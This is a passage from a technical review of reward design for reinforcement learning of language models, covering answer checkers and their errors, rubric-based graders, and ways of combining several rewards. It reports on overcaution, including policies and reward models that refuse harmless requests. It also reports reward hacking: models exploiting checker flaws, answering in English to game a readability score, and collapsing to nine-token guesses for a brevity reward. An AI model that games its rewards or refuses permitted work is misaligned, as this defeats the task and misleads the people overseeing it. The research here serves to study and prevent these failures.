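|---|---|---|
| Python error | 77 | 11 |
| Physically impossible in the simulator | 3 | 28 |
| Ran, but did not complete the task | 0 | 27 |
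| Completed the task | 0 | 14 |

On the robot tasks, the model improved mostly at writing code that runs. Of the 41 programs that ran in the simulator, 14 did what the user had asked. The team left training a comparison model without token-level rewards for future work, so these results support the combination of tools but don't isolate the effect of where the penalties were placed.

### Plans that obey the user's constraints

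A plan validator usually returns a single yes or no. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARL*, add a second reward that needs no checker. Their hardest test was TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which the model writes an itinerary that must make practical sense and meet the user's conditions, such as a budget, a type of food or no driving. The reward is

valid(y) + α·KL( policy(y|x) || policy(y|x without constraints) )

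The first term is 1 if the plan y is valid and 0 if not. For the second term, the training code computes the probabilities of the plan's tokens twice, once with the full request x and once with the constraints deleted. If the user rules out driving and the model would have written the same plan without that constraint, the two sets of probabilities agree and the term is near zero. The term grows as the constraints affect the output more. The weight α is 0.001. The usual KL penalty remains in the objective as a separate term.

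Qi and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, using only 45 requests for TravelPlanner and 100 puzzles for BlocksWorld:

| Valid plans | Before training | Validity reward only | CARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner (180 test requests) | 2.2% | 45.0% | 56.1% |
| BlocksWorld (500 test puzzles) | 31.2% | 73.8% | 77.2% |

The validator produced most of the gain, raising the number of valid plans on TravelPlanner from 4 to 81. The extra term added another 20. By itself, the term is a weak rule because it measures whether the constraints changed the plan, not whether the plan obeys them. It would also reward an itinerary that overspends because the request mentioned a budget, and only the validity reward distinguishes that itinerary from one that stays within the budget.

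Accuracy depends heavily on how the extra term is designed. When the team deleted the puzzle's goal along with the constraints, BlocksWorld accuracy fell to 71.2%, below the result with no extra term. When they replaced the KL divergence with a squared difference, training collapsed and accuracy fell to 0.2%.

### When the checker is wrong

A checker makes a false rejection when it scores a correct response as wrong, and a false acceptance when it rewards a wrong response. Suppose that two of four responses to a problem are correct, one written "1/2" and the other "0.5", and that the checker accepts only "1/2". The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the GRPO advantages are about +1.7, −0.6, −0.6 and −0.6, so training discourages the correct "0.5" as much as the two wrong answers. If all four responses were wrong and the checker accepted one by mistake, that response would get the advantage of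 +1.7.

Checkers for mathematical answers err mostly by rejecting correct ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared three widely used checkers with GPT-4o's judgements, which they had validated against human ones. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but on average they rejected 14% of the correct answers. That share reached 22% on the hardest of the four datasets and exceeded 40% on general science questions. The checkers also rejected more correct answers from stronger models, partly because those models solve problems whose answers are harder to compare.

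Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, avoided the need for a judge by rewriting correct answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning, so every rejection was certainly an error. Four checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Two settings of the same software library, counted as separate checkers, disagreed on about half of the answers. In the library's default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and a full stop at the end of an answer could be enough to cause one. These percentages do not estimate the error rate in training, since models do not produce the variants in Xin's proportions. *TinyV* (2025) instead traces most false rejections to ordinary words in the model's answer or in the reference answer.

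Xin also found a checker that accepted wrong whole numbers because it allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, a sensible margin for rounded decimals. It accepted 10,001 when the correct answer was 10,000, for example. It accepted an answer that was off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more, but not when it was smaller.

Unit tests tend to accept incorrect programs, because a program can pass a short list of tests and fail on other inputs. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that gave HumanEval, a set of Python problems, 80 times as many tests and found that measured success rates fell by up to 19 to 29%. Even a formal proof checker confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, which may not express the intended problem. The reference that a checker compares outputs with can also be wrong. In one sample of text-to-SQL data, 62% of the items had annotation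 errors, so even a checker that compared results perfectly would have scored many queries against a faulty reference.

The effect on training depends on the pattern of the errors. Suppose that they are random, with a false acceptance rate a and a false rejection rate b. A wrong response then scores a on average, and a correct one scores 1 − b. The difference between them, which is what the policy learns from, shrinks from 1 to

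1 − a − b

On MATH-500, a sample of the MATH benchmark, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers (a = 0) and rejected 10.4% of correct ones (b = 10.4%). These errors leave 1 − a − b, or about 90%, of the difference in average reward between correct and wrong answers. A language model used as the judge had a = 33.6% and b = 16.2%, which leaves about half. Random errors mainly slow learning, and some models tolerate many of them. Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards were reversed on 40% of the training questions, against 75.9% with clean rewards. The formula doesn't account for every result, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed. Systematic false acceptances are more dangerous than random ones if the policy can learn to trigger them.

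Answer checkers err mostly by rejecting correct answers, so Huang and colleagues had a small language model recheck only the rejected ones. This raised post-training average accuracy on six maths benchmarks from 55.0% to 57.3% and lengthened training by about 26%. Some of the judge models they fine-tuned for this task proved exploitable during training, even though they scored better on a fixed set of answers. For Beam, Reflection does the reverse and has the language model review what the tests have accepted. This suits code, where a pass is less reliable than a failure.

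## Rules written in words and graded by a language model

A program cannot reliably check some rules, such as one that forbids judgmental refusals. A list of forbidden words would miss "people like you always ask this" and flag a harmless quotation. Many rules of medicine, law and professional conduct are also hard to check this way, because they use words such as "reasonable" or "empathetic", whose meaning depends on the situation, and leave much unstated. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a walking tour for elderly people, which needs rest breaks and accessible routes even if the request mentions neither. For such rules, designers use a grader, a language model that reads the response and judges it.

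### From a rule to yes-or-no statements

Designers more often split a policy into statements that are either true or false of a response than have a grader read the entire policy and give each response a mark out of ten. Zhang and colleagues had annotators write two to ten yes-or-no questions per request, each about exactly one requirement. The rule "refuse briefly and politely" might become four statements: the response contains a short apology, it states that the model cannot help, it does not criticise the user, and it adds nothing else.

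Splitting a long policy or checklist into separate criteria makes the grader's task easier. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that language models classify specific statements more accurately than they rate a response against a long policy. *RubricEval* (2026), a test of graders with 3,486 judgements, found that graders were more accurate when they judged one criterion at a time than a whole checklist.

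Some rules are hard to split into parts because the response alone does not contain the evidence needed to judge them. Under the legal doctrine of disparate treatment, a low rating for a female job candidate is discriminatory only if an otherwise identical man would have been rated differently. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) therefore let the grader send the model a second version of the prompt without the demographic details and compare the two answers. They handle sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, in a similar way, because praise may be deserved.

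### OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards

Mu and colleagues, at OpenAI, wanted a chatbot that refuses dangerous requests in the right style and answers harmless ones. The usual method was to have people rank responses and train a reward model, a network that predicts their preferences. But annotators fill gaps in their instructions with their own habits. In one experiment, some favoured responses that gave users at risk of self-harm an American hotline number, which is useless to people elsewhere.

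The team instead wrote 21 propositions, such as "Response contains a short apology", and used different subsets for different kinds of request. A request for bomb-making instructions should get a "hard refusal", which consists of a brief apology and a statement that the model cannot help. A user who expresses suicidal thoughts should get a "soft refusal" with more empathy, and a harmless question should get an answer. For each kind of request, rules sort responses into five classes: ideal, acceptable but with style flaws, unacceptable, illogical, and containing disallowed content.

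A grader takes the prompt, the response and one proposition, and outputs yes or no. The method uses the probability of "yes" as the probability that the proposition is true. It estimates the probability of each class by multiplying the probabilities of the propositions that define it, then rescaling so that the classes sum to 1. Suppose, in a simplified case, that an ideal refusal must apologise, refuse and not judge. If the grader gives each condition a probability of 0.9, the product is about 0.73 before rescaling. A hard refusal has 20 of these probabilities as features, 15 for propositions and five for classes.

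The total reward adds a weighted sum of the features φ to the score from an ordinary reward model, which in the main experiments had learned only from human judgements of helpfulness:

R(x,y) = reward model(x,y) + Σ wᵢ·φᵢ(x,y)

The weights w come from synthetic comparisons. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a language model wrote four responses of known quality. For a dangerous request these were a perfect refusal, two flawed refusals and one response with the forbidden content. Whenever response a should outrank response b, the fitting procedure charges a loss of

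max(0, 1 + R(x,b) − R(x,a))

The loss is zero once a scores at least one point higher. So if the reward model scores bomb instructions two points above the refusal, the rules must score the refusal at least three points above the instructions. The fitted weights therefore correct for the particular reward model they are used with. With hand-set weights, the policy generally refused more harmless requests, although it could also be safer. Fitting takes a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category gave a low error rate.

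The researchers labelled only 518 responses by hand, marking which propositions were true of each, then revised the grader's instructions until it agreed with them well enough. They also used the perfect synthetic responses for SFT before starting reinforcement learning, so both the examples and the reward trained the model to follow the rules.

Human evaluators then compared three policies:

| Training | Responses without unsafe content | Harmless requests not refused | F1 |
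|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| With human safety feedback | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| With Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so a policy needs to do well on both to get a high score. The policy trained on human feedback was the safest, but it refused about 15% of harmless requests. For example, it apologised and declined when asked for the perfect strategy for stealing a base in baseball.

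The advantage over human feedback is well outside the margin of error. The advantage over the helpful-only policy is 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8, so the human evaluation alone doesn't settle that comparison. A test on 790 unsafe prompts from real chatbot conversations gives better evidence that the rules improved safety. An independent classifier, Llama Guard, judged 95.2% of the rule-trained policy's responses safe, against 85.7% for the helpful-only policy.

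### Grader accuracy and model size

Mu and colleagues measured how often graders of four sizes agreed with the hand labels. The largest was comparable in size to GPT-4.

| Grader | Training compute relative to the largest | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Extra small | 0.001% | 43.8% |
| Small | 0.1% | 68.1% |
| Medium | 0.5% | 74.8% |
| Large | 100% | 93.6% |

The smallest grader was less accurate than random guessing on yes-or-no questions. The averages also hide large differences between graders on single propositions. For "the response states that it cannot comply", accuracy was 94% with the small grader, 29% with the medium one and 98% with the large one. Even the large grader reached only 83% on whether a response was complete and accurate, because judging that requires knowing the answer. The team had tuned the grader's instructions on the same labelled set, so accuracy on new responses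 may be somewhat lower. Policies trained with larger graders refused fewer harmless requests and were about as safe.

Later results suggest that accuracy does not depend entirely on model size. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models that wrote out their verdicts. Weighted accuracy rose from 37.0% with 0.6 billion parameters to 88.8% with 8 billion. They then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, on the models' internal activations at the end of the prompt, leaving the models unchanged. With a probe, the accuracy of the 1.7-billion-parameter model rose from 51.8% to 87.5%. The small model had apparently represented the verdict internally but often failed to express it.

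Training a policy on science questions with the probe as the reward raised the policy's rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. Training with the 8-billion-parameter grader, which writes out its verdicts, brought the score to 0.594 and took 10.7 times as much grading time. The reported accuracies measure agreement with GPT-4o, whose verdicts matched a human audit on 90.9% of decisions by weight. On the hard part of *RubricEval*, GPT-4o was right only 56% of the time.

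A detailed rubric can make up for a weak grader. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found that small models marked exam answers as well as the most expensive ones when they had the rubric, and that nearly all the benefit came from the official answer it contained. Without the rubric, the graders gave inflated scores and agreed less with each other. Exam answers are easier to grade than empathetic refusals, though, because the grader mostly has to compare the student's answer with the official one.

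### Rubrics as Rewards

The propositions in Rule Based Rewards cover broad kinds of request, but a medical question needs its own criteria, such as the right dose for that patient. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues generated a separate rubric for each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions. A language model used the question and a reference answer to write self-contained criteria, each labelled essential, important, optional or pitfall (a likely mistake). The rubrics average 7.5 criteria.

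Gunjal and colleagues turned these rubrics into rewards in two ways. With explicit aggregation, the grader judges each criterion separately and a formula adds up the results. They set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls avoided. With implicit aggregation, the grader sees the response and the whole rubric and gives one mark from 1 to 10, which the training code rescales to between 0 and 1.

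"Rubrics as Rewards" trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, sampling 16 responses per question and using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. The baseline reward was a mark out of ten that the grader gave without a rubric. On HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the best rubric reward led to a relative improvement of up to 31% over this baseline. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, the relative improvement was up to 7%. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench test, so the policy may have improved there partly by adapting to this one grader. This is less of a concern for GPQA-Diamond because each question has a correct option.

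Implicit aggregation did best overall, even though graders have been found to be more accurate when they judge one criterion at a time. A reward also depends on how the verdicts are weighted, and a grader that sees all the criteria together can let a fatal error decide the score. Gunjal and colleagues call fixed weights brittle. In a separate comparison, removing the importance labels raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%. Explicit aggregation, however, lets a designer see which criterion earned or lost the points.

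### The formula, with a medical example

For explicit aggregation with both desirable and undesirable behaviour, let cⱼ be 1 if the grader judges criterion j true of the response, and 0 otherwise. Desirable criteria have positive weights and undesirable ones negative weights. The reward is

r = Σ wⱼ·cⱼ / (sum of the positive weights)

A response that meets every desirable criterion and no undesirable one scores 1. A bad response can score below 0.

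One medical question in Gunjal and colleagues' data is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. The standard formula gives a total deficit of 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but the reference answer recommends only about 150 mEq at first, because rapid overcorrection is dangerous. This example uses four of the seven criteria, with their original weights. Response A calculates 780 mEq and recommends the full amount. Response B recommends 150 mEq and explains why, but omits the formula.

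| Criterion | Weight | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | +5 | yes | no |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | +5 | no | yes |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | +4 | no | yes |
| Fails to mention the risk of overcorrection | −1 | yes | no |
| Reward | | (5 − 1)/14 = 0.29 | (5 + 4)/14 = 0.64 |

B rightly scores higher than A. But suppose GRPO compares A with three vague answers that meet no desirable criterion and fail to mention the risk. Each vague answer scores −1/14, or −0.07, so A has an advantage of about +1.7. Training then encourages a dose five times the recommended one, because these criteria reward the arithmetic and barely penalise the danger. Adding a criterion worth −10 for recommending the full amount would reduce A's reward to −0.43, below that of the vague answers.

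Designers can also give credit for avoiding a mistake instead of subtracting points for making it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes both versions for HealthBench and reports that credit for avoidance gives uniformly higher scores. If P is the sum of the positive weights and N the total size of the negative ones, the second score is

(P·r + N)/(P + N)

For any one prompt, this is r stretched and shifted, so GRPO computes the same advantages from either version when it divides by the standard deviation. The choice affects training if the designer omits that division or raises all negative scores to 0.

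Confusing the two versions is more serious. The medical pitfall above describes the mistake, so it makes sense to subtract a point when the statement is true. But a pitfall in the science data, also weighted −1, requires that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" a certain fact. Subtracting a point when that statement is true would punish correct answers. Gunjal and colleagues avoid the confusion in training by wording pitfalls positively and giving them positive weights.

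Negative criteria may add little in practice. *RubricHub* (2026) trained only on positive criteria because its grader was inaccurate on negative ones. Gunjal and colleagues got the same 37.2% on HealthBench with and without pitfall criteria, possibly because language models are poor at predicting which mistakes a policy will make. The bicarbonate example suggests why a well-chosen negative criterion could still matter.

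### A constitution as an adjustable reward

Gaebler and colleagues applied the same idea to the whole of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company's Claude models should behave. A language model turned the document into 329 criteria, each with a definition, a scoring scale and grading notes. The team then revised them so that each measured one behaviour in one direction. For instance, overly harsh and overly soft feedback became separate criteria, so a designer can penalise one without encouraging the other.

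Only 89 criteria either varied enough to be useful in the experiments or were needed for them. The team had each model rank several responses to a prompt according to the constitution, then fitted linear weights to reproduce the rankings. The fit assumes that the probability of a response coming first is proportional to exp(Σ wⱼ·φⱼ), where wⱼ is the weight on criterion j and φⱼ is the response's score on it. Mu and colleagues had fitted weights to a ranking that the designers prescribed. Here, a designer can first use the weights to see what a model favours when it judges responses, and then change the weights.

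To shift political lean, for example, the team used

new reward = old reward + (b/2)·σ·(conservative score − liberal score)

The two scores measure how fully a response argues each side. σ is the standard deviation of the old reward and makes b comparable across models. Raising b moved all three models tested towards conservative positions, including on topics absent from training. Raising the weight on helpfulness made responses more helpful but also more harmful. The two adjustments worked largely independently, although more weight on helpfulness shifted some models towards liberal answers.

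For Gemma, one of the three models, the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive, even though the constitution discourages sycophancy. The team could see this weight and replace it with a penalty, whereas the same preference would have been hard to find in an ordinary reward model. The trained models' ratings of a text then depended less on whether the user claimed to like or dislike it.

In another experiment, the team altered preference labels to favour gender-stereotyped job recommendations. Policies trained with ordinary reward models picked up the bias, while those trained with the rubric changed little. The rubric had a criterion for whether men and women were treated differently but none for which sex benefited, so fitting its weights to the altered labels could do little to reproduce the stereotype.

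These experiments used the reward to select the best response to each prompt from a fixed pool, then trained the model on the selected responses with SFT rather than reinforcement learning. A policy trained on its own responses could learn to exploit flaws in the 89 criteria, and the experiments did not test how well the designer's control would hold up in that case. The designer also has no direct control over behaviour that the rubric leaves out.

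### Fixed or prompt-specific rubrics

A fixed rubric is short enough for people to check. Mu and colleagues, for example, could compare the grader with human labels on every proposition. A fixed rubric also holds every response to the same standard, and a change to one proposition applies to every later response. But it cannot include facts specific to one prompt, such as the correct dose for a particular patient. Gunjal and colleagues tried a generic list, with criteria such as "response is concise", and it did worse than their prompt-specific rubrics.

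Prompt-specific rubrics are much harder to audit than fixed rules. The medical set alone contains almost 155,000 criteria, and each new question needs a new rubric. Some criteria fall between fixed and prompt-specific. *RubricRAG* (2026) distinguishes five general criteria for medical answers, 37 criteria that many questions share, and criteria for a single question. A designer can combine fixed rules, which suit conduct that recurs in the same form, with prompt-specific ones, which suit facts.

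### Experts or language models as authors

Experts know which omissions are dangerous, but their time is expensive, and HealthBench needed about 48,000 criteria from clinicians. Expertise also doesn't guarantee consistency. *GAPS* (2025), a competing medical benchmark, criticizes HealthBench's human-written weights for lacking a transparent rationale and a formal link to the strength of the medical evidence. It generates its criteria from clinical guidelines instead.

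Having a language model write the criteria takes little work, but the model misses requirements that people infer. On 1,147 difficult comparisons between two responses, Zhang and colleagues found a 27% gap in accuracy between graders using human rubrics and graders using their own. Bad criteria can be worse than none. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, reports that naively generated rubrics reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, another test of graders, from 55.6% to 42.9%.

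The gap may largely close when the generator has a good answer to work from. Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others:

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Mark out of ten, no rubric | 23.9% |
| Mark out of ten, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Generated rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Generated rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |
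| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

The last two scores are too close to show that generated rubrics are better, but they suggest that the expert's knowledge matters more than who words the criteria. A reference answer can supply that knowledge, and so can source documents. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues derived rubrics from roughly 100,000 scientific and technical documents that the grader could consult but the policy never saw. The trained model also improved on four reasoning benchmarks unrelated to those documents.

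Better methods of generating rubrics also help when no expert is involved. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) tests draft rubrics on sample responses, adds missing criteria and removes shallow ones. Scores from its rubrics agreed with scores from expert rubrics 9% better than those from the best competing method. A policy trained with its rubrics did 4.5% better on HealthBench than one trained with rubrics from the strongest alternative generator.

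### Direct reward or a distilled reward model

The grader can score every response during training, or it can label comparisons in advance to train a reward model. The second approach, distillation, takes less computation. With 16 responses per prompt and an average of 7.5 criteria, grading each criterion separately takes about 120 judgements per prompt, while a distilled model scores each response once. *OpenRubrics* (2026) trained a dedicated reward model that still uses rubrics. The model beat baselines of similar size by 8.4%, and the gains carried over to policies trained with it.

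A reward model can fail to learn the rules distilled into its training data. This happened with Mu and colleagues' human-feedback baseline, whose first version refused every harmless request in the evaluation. The annotators had followed detailed instructions, but only a third of the comparisons for harmless prompts included a refusal as a bad example. The reward model's training data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones, and the model scored refusals of harmless requests almost as highly as helpful answers. Safety comparisons made up only 1% of the data. The team fixed the data by inserting refusals from a list of about 50, and the results given earlier come from the fixed version.

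A direct reward penalises an unnecessary refusal whenever the policy writes one, and designers can edit a rule without collecting new comparisons. But a direct reward also exposes the policy to the grader's mistakes throughout training, and policies can learn to exploit them. Xie and colleagues' probe is a compromise that distils the verdict on a single criterion, so grading takes little compute, and still uses the criterion's wording as input, so designers can edit the rubric.

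## Combining several rewards into one training signal

Many reward designs add several scores together. Their weights, such as those in the Think2SQL reward, may differ considerably from the scores' relative influence on training. Under GRPO, a score's influence also depends on how widely it varies among the responses to a prompt and how easily the policy can earn it.

### Rewards that vary more count for more

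Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how closely GRPO's advantage follows each reward in a sum. For uncorrelated rewards and a large group, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

σᵢ/σ

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i and σ that of the total. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the total has √26, or about 5.1. The correlations are then 0.20 and 0.98, and the policy learns little from the less variable reward. A designer could correct this with weights, but would have to know the standard deviations in advance.

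MO-GRPO instead normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results. Both correlations in the example become 0.71, and with K uncorrelated rewards each correlation is 1/√K.

Ichihara and colleagues tested this on translation from English into Japanese. One reward was BLEURT, a learned score for accuracy, and the other was a readability score that falls when a text uses difficult Japanese words. Llama-3.2-3B, trained with GRPO, began to answer in simple English, which contains no difficult Japanese words, and its readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. GPT-4o-mini, which judged overall quality, preferred the trained model's output to the untrained model's 35.6% of the time. With MO-GRPO, readability reached 0.69, accuracy 0.66 and the preference rate 68.8%.

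In a similar experiment with Chinese, GRPO raised the share of output in the wrong language from 14.7% to 68.7%, whereas MO-GRPO lowered it to 5.6%. After the team added a large penalty for this, the shares fell to 1.2% for GRPO and 0.6% for MO-GRPO, and the preference rates were close, at 71.5% and 74.0%. So most of the damage came from the missing rule, and normalisation mainly reduced the reward for exploiting its absence. Scaling the rewards by means and standard deviations measured before training also prevented the exploit in Japanese.

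Giving rewards equal influence is also a choice of priorities, and often the wrong one. Ichihara and colleagues give safety and style as objectives that should not count equally. In another experiment, they paired a reward model that favours long answers with a reward for staying near a reference length. MO-GRPO left both scores almost where they had started. The researchers consider this the right outcome for conflicting rewards, but it also means training achieved very little.

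### What a summed reward hides

NVIDIA researchers arrived at the same separate normalisation from a different problem. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO* (group reward-decoupled normalisation policy optimisation), start with two responses and two yes-or-no rewards. Suppose one response meets neither rule and the other meets one, so the totals are 0 and 1. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation 0.71, which gives advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. (Liu and colleagues divide the squared differences by one less than the number of responses. Dividing by the number of responses would give −1 and +1.)

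If the better response meets both rules, the totals are 0 and 2. The differences from the mean double, but so does the standard deviation, so the advantages are again −0.71 and +0.71. GRPO therefore reinforces a response that meets both rules only as strongly as one that meets a single rule. GDPO normalises each reward before adding them, so each contributes −0.71 and +0.71, and the sums are −1.41 and +1.41.

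| Totals of the two responses | GRPO | GRPO without the division | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −1, +1 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.5, +0.5 | −0.71, +0.71 |
| 1 and 1, each meeting a different rule | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the last row, one rule gives +0.71 and −0.71 and the other gives −0.71 and +0.71, so the two cancel. The same happens with three responses that score 1, 1, 0 on one reward and 0, 0, 1 on the other. Their normalised scores are 0.58, 0.58, −1.15 and −0.58, −0.58, 1.15, which add up to zero at equal weights. Liu and colleagues, who describe this example, write that GDPO gives the responses non-zero advantages, but that is true only of each reward by itself. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) proves that the scores cancel like this whenever every response in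 a group meets exactly one of two rules.

This is reasonable if the rules matter equally, since none of the responses is better overall. If some rules matter more, the designer can break the tie with unequal weights. But *RVPO* (2026) points out that success on one rule can still make up for failure on another, because GDPO averages the normalised scores.

In full, GDPO computes the advantage of each response in three steps:

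1. For each reward k, Aₖ = (rₖ − group mean of rₖ) / (group standard deviation of rₖ).
2. The weighted sum is A = w₁A₁ + … + wₙAₙ.
3. The final advantage is (A − batch mean) / (batch standard deviation), where the batch contains the responses to all the prompts in one training step.

The batch-level step keeps the advantages at a stable size. Without it, adding rewards would make the advantages larger, by a factor of √n for n uncorrelated rewards of equal weight, and the updates would grow too. Some of the team's runs without this step failed to converge. The step doesn't bring back the original problem, because it divides the advantages of every group in the batch by the same number. A response that meets both rules still has twice the advantage of one that meets only one.

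### GDPO's experiments

Liu and colleagues first trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools, using 4,000 examples with known correct calls. A format reward was 0 or 1. A correctness reward ran from −3 to 3, depending on how well the tool names, parameter names and values matched. The results are averages over five runs, tested on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard:

| Training | 1.5B: accuracy | 1.5B: correct format | 3B: accuracy | 3B: correct format |
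|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9% | 4.7% | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% | – | – |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% | 40.9% | 82.2% |

Dropping the division by the standard deviation separates totals of 1 and 2, as the earlier table shows, but the model trained this way never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training. The difference in reward scales may also have contributed. Without the division, total rewards span at most 1 in a group whose responses differ only in format, but can span up to 6 in groups whose responses differ in correctness, so those groups can dominate the batch.

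In *Make Sparse Rewards Count*, Zheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on a newer version of the leaderboard. GDPO again did better than GRPO, mostly on format. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, correct format was 81.0% under GRPO and 97.1% under GDPO, and accuracy was 48.5% under GRPO and 50.4% under GDPO.

The mathematics experiments combined a reward for a correct answer with one for staying within 4,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues trained three models on about 40,000 competition problems, with 16 responses per problem. On AIME, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO for every model, by 6.3 points for DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, 2.9 for DeepSeek-R1-7B and 2.3 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. It also produced fewer overlong responses. On the four other benchmarks, GDPO was always more accurate with the smallest model. With the two larger models, the difference was always less than a point and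 sometimes favoured GRPO. All three models were less accurate on AIME after GDPO than before training, so the length limit still reduced their accuracy.

The coding experiment trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on 24,000 problems with two rewards, one for the share of tests passed and one for length, given only if the program passed every test. GDPO raised the share of tests passed on four benchmarks by 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points over GRPO, with a similar number of overlong responses. The team then added a third reward for programs that run without errors. With all three rewards, the two methods passed about the same share of tests, but GDPO's rate of overlong responses was 2.7 to 4.1 points lower and its rate of programs with errors was 0.7 to 2.0 points lower.

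### Easy rewards come first, whatever their weight

In the mathematics runs with DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps under both methods, while correctness fell. A model can shorten its answers much more easily than it can solve harder problems. Liu and colleagues tried to restore the priority of correctness by lowering the weight on length for the 7-billion-parameter model. The share of overlong AIME responses barely changed at weights of 0.75 and 0.5, and clearly rose only at 0.25.

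Hard prompts explain part of this. If no response in a group is correct, only the length scores differ, and GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation cancels their weight, as it does for the small format reward in SRPO. GDPO preserves the weight by applying it after the division, but the policy can still learn only about length from that group.

Easy rewards also provide a usable comparison more often. Zheng and colleagues note that if a response earns a yes-or-no reward with probability p, the scores in a group of G responses differ with probability

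1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

The chance that four responses to a prompt don't all earn the same reward is 87.5% if the reward is earned half the time, but 3.9% if it is earned 1% of the time. Zheng and colleagues' method, DARA, gives more weight to rewards that rarely vary. In their tool-calling runs, the format reward reached 0.8 after 14 or 15 steps with DARA, 19 with GDPO and 34 with GRPO. DARA's final results were close to GDPO's.

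Training still favours an easy reward when each reward is normalised separately, but less strongly. Suppose that two of four responses are short but wrong, one is correct but long, and one is both long and wrong. GRPO gives each of the first three an advantage of +0.5. Separate normalisation gives the correct response +0.63 and each short one +0.37. The correct response now has a larger advantage than either short one, but the two short ones still have a larger combined advantage of +0.73.

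Li and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model, GRPO on an unweighted sum always ends with the easier behaviour, even if the policy initially favours the harder one. They then trained Qwen3-4B on mathematics with a second reward for answers under 200 tokens:

| Reward | Solved within four attempts | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Correctness and brevity, equal weights | 22.0% | 9 |
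| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity | 21.3% | 9 |
| MO-GRPO | 21.7% | 9 |
| Brevity paid only if correct | 58.1% | 175 |

At nine tokens, the model was writing only a guess. A version with a learned multiplier collapsed in the same way. The 200-token limit is much stricter than Liu and colleagues' limit of 4,000. Most solutions fit within 4,000 tokens, which is probably why their models kept most of their accuracy.

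A weight that is safe for one model can also fail for another. In a second test, Li and colleagues rewarded negative answers, which are correct for only about 5% of the problems. With a weight of 0.1 on this reward, Qwen3-4B kept solving problems, but Qwen3-1.7B eventually gave negative answers almost every time, and smaller weights only delayed this collapse.

### Paying the secondary reward only after the primary one

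The last row of the table uses a gate. In the database example, the gate withheld the whole reward. Here it withholds only the secondary reward, r₂, until the primary reward, r₁, reaches a threshold t:

gated r₂ = r₂ if r₁ ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

A short wrong answer now earns no more than a long wrong one, while a short correct answer still earns more than a long correct one. Liu and colleagues applied the gate to the length reward for DeepSeek-R1-7B, with these results on AIME:

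| Training | Accuracy | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, plain length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, plain length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, gated length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, gated length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the gate, GDPO improved on the untrained model's accuracy, but more responses were overlong. The gate also made the effect of the weights more predictable. Lowering the weight on the gated reward from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of overlong responses, whereas changing the weight on the plain reward had given erratic results.

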